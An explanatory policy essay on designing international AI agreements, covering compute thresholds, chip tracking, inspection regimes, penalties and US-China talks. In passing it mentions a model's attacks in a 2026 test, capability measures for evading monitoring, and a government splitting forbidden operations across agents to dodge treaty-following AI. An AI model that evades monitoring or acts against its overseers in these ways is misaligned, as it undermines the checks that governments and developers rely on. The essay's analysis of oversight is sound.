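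### New nerve agents on the chemical lists

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a novichok, a type of nerve agent first made in the Soviet Union. The Chemical Weapons Convention already prohibited the attack, because it bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not its schedules list the chemical. But listing a chemical gives the OPCW the right to monitor it, as Chemistry World explains, and novichoks were not listed.

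Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia objected at first, but changed its position after other states accepted its proposal to add further chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The parties approved both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, the first time they had changed the convention's lists of chemicals.

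The procedure probably encouraged this bargain. A single party can defeat an amendment to the convention's main text by voting against it, so Russia could have blocked one. An objection to an annex change only sends the change to the conference, which can approve it by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. Russia therefore risked losing the vote and getting nothing for its own proposal.

The changes took effect for every party on 7 June 2020 without any state having to submit a formal acceptance, but states did have to check whether their own laws covered the new chemicals. The convention set no deadline for declaring laboratories that were already working with them, so the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) asked states to declare such laboratories by 2 October if the work would continue in 2021. States had to report transfers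 from 7 June, but their declarations of past activities, due the following March, covered only the period since that date. If inspectors found work with the new chemicals before the March deadline, they would note it without legal consequences for the state.

An AI treaty would need similar transition rules whenever it lowered a threshold, because some training runs would already be under way. It could also combine a general rule with a list, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Novichoks went unmonitored for 27 months after the Salisbury attack, but the convention's general rule made using them illegal throughout. Under an AI treaty, parties could be required to report any model with certain dangerous abilities, however the developer trained it, with a compute threshold for routine declarations.

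### One set of climate reporting rules

The UNFCCC used to have two reporting systems. Industrialised countries filed yearly inventories and detailed reports every two years, while developing countries filed simpler updates. The division dated from 1992, so South Korea and Singapore still counted as developing countries for reporting long after they had become rich. The Paris Agreement required its parties to write common reporting rules, which they adopted by decision in 2018. They had agreed to this procedure when they ratified the agreement, so they did not have to ratify the rules separately. The first reports under the new rules were due in 2024.

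A developing country that lacks capacity can still use easier requirements at specified points. For example, its inventory may cover three greenhouse gases instead of seven. It must state which easier requirements it has used and why, and estimate when it will improve. The expert reviewers can't dispute its claim that it needs them.

Many governments told the UNFCCC that their experience with the older reports had made the change easier. Some had trouble applying the flexibility rules, and one asked for a manual to help reviewers treat countries consistently. An AI treaty could likewise use one form for everyone and name the permitted exemptions in advance. For example, a country with few trained officials might report only its total number of chips. But a state with large data centres should not be able to exempt itself just by saying it lacks staff.

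### How quickly a compute threshold ages

A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whichever year it is emitted, but the compute needed to train a model with a given ability keeps falling as developers improve their methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale of ability. They measured how much ability rose with compute within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models in the same generation share a training method. They attributed any improvement in frontier models beyond what added compute would explain to better methods.

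On their scale, multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) adds 0.168 points, and better methods add 0.297 points a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore:

- *e*^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The uncertainty is large. Estimates for the separate Llama generations range from no saving to fiftyfold. Following the best training methods instead of the best models gives a central estimate of ninefold. Progress used to be slower. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed for one image-recognition task halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a later estimate of threefold a year.

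The next table applies these rates to a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today:

| Yearly saving | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 53 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 months |

If training methods become six times more efficient each year, lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations would make up for only 15 months of progress. That progress would also make training harder to detect. A site with 1,000 chips would now need almost eight years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations. Using the methods of two years later, it could train an equally capable model in about 80 days, and satellites would rarely identify such a small site.

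Training compute thresholds may already be out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's reporting duty for new frontier models would not cover them because its threshold is 10²⁶. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic supported California's threshold as a starting point but has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026.

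As backslashN argued in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the disclosure is bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips, because smaller, unmonitored groups may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the effect on agreements would depend on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may therefore still cover the few most capable models, but probably not for long.

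### Lower thresholds and capability tests

A treaty could lower its threshold automatically. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2027 that was divided by six each year would fall to 4.6 × 10²³ in 2030. A site with 100 chips could finish a run of that size in about four and a half months, so the treaty would cover many small companies and universities. The investor David Sacks has objected to a threshold of 10²⁵ in a draft American law written by Anthropic, warning that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A falling threshold would strengthen his objection, though the treaty could give small developers lighter duties than large ones.

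A fixed schedule for lowering the threshold could also be wrong. If compute needs fell threefold a year instead of sixfold, the threshold would be four times lower than it should be after two years. Even developers find such trends hard to predict. In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025). Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were still below that figure. An automatic reduction would work better as a default that the parties could correct each year.

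Whether governments should lower the compute threshold depends on its purpose. If they want to know about every model that could help someone make a weapon, they must lower it as the compute needed to train such a model falls. If they want to follow only the leading developers, they need to lower it only if those developers start using less compute.

Capability tests measure more directly what governments are worried about, but they also become outdated. Ho and colleagues note that models reach the top scores on most benchmarks within years or even months. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that companies built harder tests to show that their models remained below dangerous levels, and that models were approaching the limits of some leading tests by early 2026. Trials with people may stay useful for longer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body,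 describes trials in which novices simulate key steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help. But these trials are slow, and no test of a finished model can trigger a notice before training begins.

A single technical measure can also be misleading. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan replied with data on three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that their losses were almost identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. A limit on loss alone could encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan would combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can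 evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new systems. Developers would find this combination harder to exploit, but rival governments would also have more trouble agreeing on it.

### Duties on companies

Duties could apply to a whole company instead of to each model. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company record all the computing it does, in chip-hours, and the purpose of each job. This would cover the many experiments companies run to find better training methods, even if none of them reaches a threshold for a single model.

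Rising budgets would keep the leading companies above a spending threshold. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have missed the company in 2023 but would cover it now. It would still miss a small team that used newer methods to match an old frontier model with one thirty-sixth of the compute. The duty would also have to cover government laboratories, or a state could move sensitive work into one. Company-wide records would therefore work better alongside a threshold for training runs than in place of it.

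### Delegation and consent

Any of these rules would need regular revision, and even the Montreal Protocol's adjustment process may be too slow. A proposal requires six months' notice, and an adopted change takes effect after a further six months, so the process takes at least a year. If a proposal just misses the deadline for one annual meeting, it takes about two years. If the compute needed for the same result fell sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of 36 in that time.

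A standing expert panel could act faster. The EU's AI Act already delegates some of this power to the European Commission, which can change the 10²⁵ threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, including after an alert from its scientific panel. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the parties make the decisions and expert panels only advise them.

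The main objection to delegation is that a state could end up with duties it never accepted. A parliament might ratify a treaty that covers three companies and find two years later that the treaty covers 300. Courts may also resist such delegation. In 2006 an American appeals court held that a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, was not law it could enforce. The court warned that treating such decisions as law would raise constitutional problems, because an international body would be making rules for Americans.

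Treaties include several safeguards on how their obligations are updated. The Montreal Protocol limits what an adjustment can change and requires expert evidence, notice and a large majority. Under MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, changes to the technical annexes can take effect without each state's active approval, unless objections come from a third of the parties or from parties that control half of the world's merchant shipping. The whaling convention lets individual states opt out of changes. Norway opted out of the 1982 ban on commercial whaling and still hunts whales.

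An AI treaty could let a panel move the threshold within a fixed range, perhaps by no more than a factor of ten a year, while new kinds of duty would still need an amendment. The parties could have 60 days to block a change by a large enough vote. Individual opt-outs would make it easier for governments to accept a panel, but they would be risky because so few countries host the largest developers. If the United States opted out of a lower threshold, most of the world's largest AI supercomputers would remain under the old one, and China would have a strong reason to opt out as well.

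## Proposed AI agreements compared

The first researchers to study older treaties for lessons about AI did not draft agreements. In 2023, Baker examined which nuclear verification methods might work for AI chips. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues compared the powers and governing bodies of nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements, and studied cases in which states broke them. Others have since used this history to design whole systems.

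The most detailed proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. It would ban large training runs to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, under which the United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's AI companies.

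Other proposals set fewer limits or none. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a three-layer inspectorate, and Shih and colleagues offer verification methods that could serve many agreements. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio combines climate diplomacy with nuclear-style checks. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank IAPS, sets out a structure for talks. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that would themselves refuse orders that break a treaty.

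| Design | Who declares what | To whom | Who checks | After a breach | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Governments: chip clusters and medium-sized training runs | A new international agency | The agency, by constant monitoring and challenge inspections | More monitoring, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force | NPT, CWC and US–Soviet treaties |
| Plan A | Governments and companies: chips and all AI research | Everyone | Anyone, plus the rival's auditors at data centres | Destruction of computing capacity built under the deal | Nuclear arms control and deterrence |
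| Whole-lab inspection | AI companies: records, code and premises | American and Chinese inspectors | The same inspectors | Export controls or sabotage | US–Soviet warhead inspections |
| Three-layer inspectorate | Governments and companies: power, chip-export and cloud data | A new international body | That body | An anomaly triggers an inspection; penalties left open | CWC and CTBT |
| Shih and colleagues' methods | The two governments: specific claims | Each other | People, proofs or equipment | Depends on the agreement | Several past cases of cooperation |
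| Palacio's "AI Paris Agreement" | Governments and companies: commitments and incidents | Technical and political bodies | Independent testers | Unspecified consequences, imposed by political bodies | Paris Agreement and nuclear non-proliferation |
| IAPS dialogue | Both governments: AI incidents | Each other | Joint groups of officials and specialists | Consultation and review | US–Chinese agreement on military safety at sea |
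| Treaty-following AI | Governments: the treaty text that their agents must obey | The other parties | The agent refuses forbidden orders; others verify its design | The state that deployed the agent answers for it | Ordinary treaty law |

### Chips, training runs and research

The four designs that monitor how companies develop AI all rely on tracking chips. MIRI's rules are the strictest. Within 120 days, each government would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared site. It would also have to file a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the agency certified their destruction.

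MIRI's treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties. It would also ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations. A government would have to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it started and hand over all the training code. The treaty's agency could refuse or pause the run. If the agency didn't respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the agency could extend that period any number of times.

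A simple calculation shows why the cluster limit is so low. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the speed assumed in earlier examples, 16 chips would reach the two thresholds as follows:

- 10²² operations: 10²² ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days
- 10²⁴ operations: 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 160 million seconds, or about five years

An owner with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore train a small model undetected but would need years to train a forbidden one. This protection would weaken as training methods improved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, another version of MIRI's proposal, assumes that the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years the same 16 chips could train a model in about 67 days that matches one trained with 10²⁴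 operations today.

MIRI would restrict research into better training methods. This would keep dangerous knowledge from spreading but require watching individual scientists. MIRI's proposed agency could interview researchers and monitor where they worked. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Plan A would instead publish new methods so that every government could see them and discuss whether to ban any. Publication would make a dangerous method easier to spot but also easier to copy.

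Researchers also disagree about where compute limits should start. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Some proposals would allow larger runs only in a joint international laboratory, and some would forbid the largest ones. The range is wide partly because researchers know little about how much compute it takes to make a model dangerous.

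### Who would see the information

The agency MIRI proposes would keep the details of declared training runs secret unless it found a violation. Its council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Those five would have no veto, so the other members could outvote the United States and China. The other version of the proposal starts with a council of only those two countries. This seems more likely to attract them, but it would probably let either country protect itself from adverse decisions.

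MIRI's treaty would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But a majority of the council would first have to approve each one, which is a higher bar than the Chemical Weapons Convention sets. No government has requested a challenge inspection even under that convention, so the limit of 20 would probably matter less than the vote.

Under whole-lab inspection, each government's inspectors would have desks in the other country's laboratories and could read, but not change, staff messages, code and computing logs. Most AI companies already keep such records, and the inspectors could direct the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search them. AI Frontiers argues that this could start without new technology, whereas verification methods that protect secrets may need years of work.

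The drawback is that each side's inspectors would learn almost everything the other side's companies know. AI Frontiers argues that published research, foreign spies and employees who change jobs already spread most of this knowledge. That may be true of general ideas, but inspectors with read-only access to everything would learn more than spies do, and faster. They could also learn how a company protects its model weights, which would help a government that wanted to steal or sabotage them.

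Plan A would go further by making the research public. Researchers outside a company could read its training code and repeat its experiments, although model weights and customer data would stay protected. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee explains the appeal. When METR prepared its 2026 report on risks at four AI companies, it had to show in advance how each question related to risk, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the answers. A friend of the employee compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

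If everyone could see the research, METR would not have to guess which questions to ask, and rival companies' engineers could point out violations. But companies would lose most of their trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The METR employee therefore expects governments to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

Shih and colleagues' approach could reduce how much information anyone needs to see. They start by turning a broad goal into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, "we develop AI responsibly" is too vague to verify, but it could be replaced with "this site carried out no training run above 10²⁶ operations in March". Inspectors might check that claim against the site's logs, or the owner might supply a mathematical proof or install monitoring equipment. The three methods would reveal different amounts of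 information and could fail in different ways, so governments could combine them.

### Penalties and disputes

Under MIRI's draft, a government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, parties could sabotage or bomb data centres, including those of countries outside the treaty. The other parties would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but a nuclear-armed country seems very unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its own territory.

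Under MIRI's proposal, a government that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Older treaties let a party keep its factories and weapons programmes when it left. MIRI's rule would stop a government from using the treaty to prepare for a race, but it might also deter governments from joining.

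Plan A depends on each side being able to destroy computing capacity that the other built under the agreement. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, Plan A's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo suggests remote kill switches controlled by the rival, or data centres in third countries. The United States might build its data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada, where destroying a building would be less likely to start a world war. Each country would regulate its own companies, so the plan would not need a global regulator.

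*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A has no way to settle disagreements short of destroying compute. In the scenario, a Chinese company in 2031 makes progress on AI that keeps learning on the job, and governments disagree about whether to prohibit it. Such disputes would probably be common, because the parties would write many of the rules only after seeing the research. MIRI's council and short deadlines would suit these disputes better than Plan A's arrangements.

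Palacio wants political bodies to impose consequences on governments that ignore their commitments but does not say what the consequences should be. Andersson Sundén and colleagues specify how an anomaly would lead to an inspection but also leave penalties open. Under either proposal, governments would still have to negotiate penalties, the most contentious part of the negotiation.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

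*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building part of the enforcement into governments' AI agents, which would carry out all orders except those that broke a chosen treaty. If the treaty banned attacks on hospital networks, an army cyber command's agent would refuse to carry one out, even if a general ordered it. The other parties would not need to read the army's orders, so monitoring could be much less intrusive. If the agent broke the treaty anyway, the government would be legally responsible under the proposal.

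The agent would also have to interpret the treaty. It could follow the ordinary international rules for doing so, or the parties could write special rules and set up a tribunal. The agent might manage clear cases, but a government could still try to divide a forbidden operation into harmless-looking tasks and give each to a different agent.

Other governments would have to verify that the army was using the agent they had approved and was not also running one without the restriction. They would also need confidence that the agent would behave as designed, and Claude Mythos 5's attacks in the British test of July 2026 are a reason to doubt that it would. Treaty-following agents could support an agreement on how governments use AI, but they would do little to reveal a secret training run.

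### Transparency before limits or with them

The designs differ most over whether governments should share information before they agree on limits. Paris-style proposals generally put information sharing first. *Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026) argues that a binding global treaty may be unachievable because countries' interests and technical abilities differ so much. It recommends voluntary commitments, shared goals, gradual implementation and technical help for developing countries. Palacio's version would add compulsory incident reports and independent tests of the most dangerous systems.

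MIRI wants a ban, but its two texts differ on how to achieve it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes starting with confidence-building and transparency because governments aren't yet willing to accept the full agreement. The annotations to the draft treaty advise against smaller steps that let AI research continue, because their authors think the situation is already out of control. The difference is mainly about politics, since both texts eventually require the same kind of ban.

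A good argument for negotiating limits and transparency together is that limits can make inspections worth accepting. In the earlier example of the security condition, letting inspectors sample computing records did a government 4 units of harm through lost secrets, but the agreement brought it 6 units of benefit by preventing an arms race. A reporting scheme without limits might bring the same government only 2 units of benefit, so it would refuse the inspectors. Each side accepted New START's inspections partly because the treaty also limited the other's missiles.

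The type of limit also affects how much inspectors need to see. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares four options. Under total transparency, everyone sees the research and can help decide which parts are dangerous. Under a complete ban on research that needs a lot of compute, inspectors would only have to check compute declarations and visit sites, without seeing any algorithms. Another option keeps auditors inside research data centres and lets so little information out that everyone else has to trust the auditors.

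A partial limit may need the most intrusive checks, because inspectors have to tell legal training from illegal training, as the Americans had to distinguish the legal SS-25 missile from the banned SS-20. A total ban would be easier to verify, but governments would have to give up far more.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a compromise. Governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on what work to slow or stop if those signs appeared. Scholefield and colleagues make a similar proposal, which would require audits above a compute threshold and let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

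These proposals would make transparency useful immediately and postpone the burdens of a limit, so governments might accept them more readily. However, the proposals would need a neutral way to decide when a warning sign had appeared. A company close to a breakthrough, and the government that hoped to benefit from it, would have strong reasons to argue that no sign had appeared.

### Why AI may not fit older treaties

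Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that AI differs from chemical weapons because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of whether a substance is present. Palacio adds that AI is more widespread than nuclear technology and that software spreads easily once written.

Supporters of treaties reply that an agreement could cover large-scale training without covering every use of AI. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, outlines workable approaches but forecasts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices such as weapons. MIRI says its plan assumes that frontier AI still needs a lot of specialised computing. The supporters' reply is good while that remains true, but every improvement in training methods weakens it. Restricting research would preserve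 it for longer, but many democracies might reject such restrictions.

Treaties may also take too long. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* notes that 21 years of climate conferences led to the Paris Agreement, whose main emissions commitments aren't binding. But far fewer countries matter for frontier AI than for climate change, and governments adopted the convention on nuclear accident alerts five months after Chernobyl. The United States and China could reach a short agreement similarly quickly if both wanted it. A treaty with a new agency, inspectors in every data centre and rules on research would almost certainly take years.

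Even a well-monitored treaty could collapse if one side stopped benefiting from it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a government has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep obeying as technology and power shift. He also disputes that verification removes the need for trust, because the parties must still trust the inspectors, the equipment and the initial chip declarations.

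Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the plan is expected to trace 98.5% of existing chips. If there were 10 million chips in the world, 150,000 would be untraced, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days. Kokotajlo argues that a secret project couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That would be reassuring if open research continued and the secret project used similar methods, but less so under a ban like MIRI's, where even a modest hidden project could pull ahead of everyone who complied.

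### The fear of losing the lead

MIRI accepts that the United States would lose its lead in AI under an agreement. It estimates that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* reports a similar worry among Americans about national regulation, and predicts that China and the United States will be less willing to regulate themselves on AI than on climate change.

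The usual reply is that each side would accept the limits only if it could check that the other was complying. AI Frontiers adds that rogue AI, mass unemployment or a terrorist with a new weapon could harm both the United States and China, wherever the technology came from. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that even American rules alone would slow China somewhat, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable.

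These replies are more persuasive to a government that fears losing control of AI than to one that mainly fears losing the race. A country in the lead that thinks it can build superintelligence safely, and will gain lasting power from it, may reject an agreement even if its rival would comply fully. A serious incident or stronger evidence about the risks might settle that disagreement, but better verification can't.

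### Smaller steps instead of a treaty

Many specialists in US–China relations would begin with much less ambitious steps. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the two countries to improve safety separately, out of self-interest, and recommends talks that help each understand the other's practices, for example by sharing ways to detect dangerous capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the new dialogue as an arms control negotiation. It argues that even defining shared red lines for cyber operations or military escalation is too much to expect from the next phase.

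The IAPS proposal would give this approach a permanent structure. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, who would consult each other after an incident. The two countries could set up this structure without agreeing on compute thresholds or admitting inspectors.

China's public proposals also leave much of the verification undefined. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, President Xi called in July 2026 for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Tanner and colleagues report that China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI. Shih and colleagues' paper, which has Chinese co-authors, addresses verification more directly and could give both governments a common technical starting point.

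Recent events support the case for modest aims. Before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) said a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but narrower cooperation was possible. The two leaders then announced a dialogue and an incident channel, but no limits or inspections. But small steps can become a substitute for larger ones. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification system after nearly 40 years of information exchanges.

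### Transparency without limits

One objection to relying on reports alone is that companies could describe a dangerous race without slowing it. The Paris Agreement gives this objection some support. According to Harvard International Review, governments can choose weak or unrealistic targets and may avoid criticising others because their own record is poor. MIRI likewise rejects voluntary chip declarations as a basis for verifying a ban, because some owners would refuse to take part and the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

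The METR employee's experience suggests that researchers don't yet know enough about AI to write good limits, and that outside scrutiny could show them which practices are dangerous. Scrutiny can also change decisions before a treaty exists, because governments, customers and employees can respond to what they learn. But it works only if it reveals more than companies would choose to publish anyway. An annual form listing company policies would be easy to negotiate, but a rival government would learn almost nothing from it about whether to slow down.
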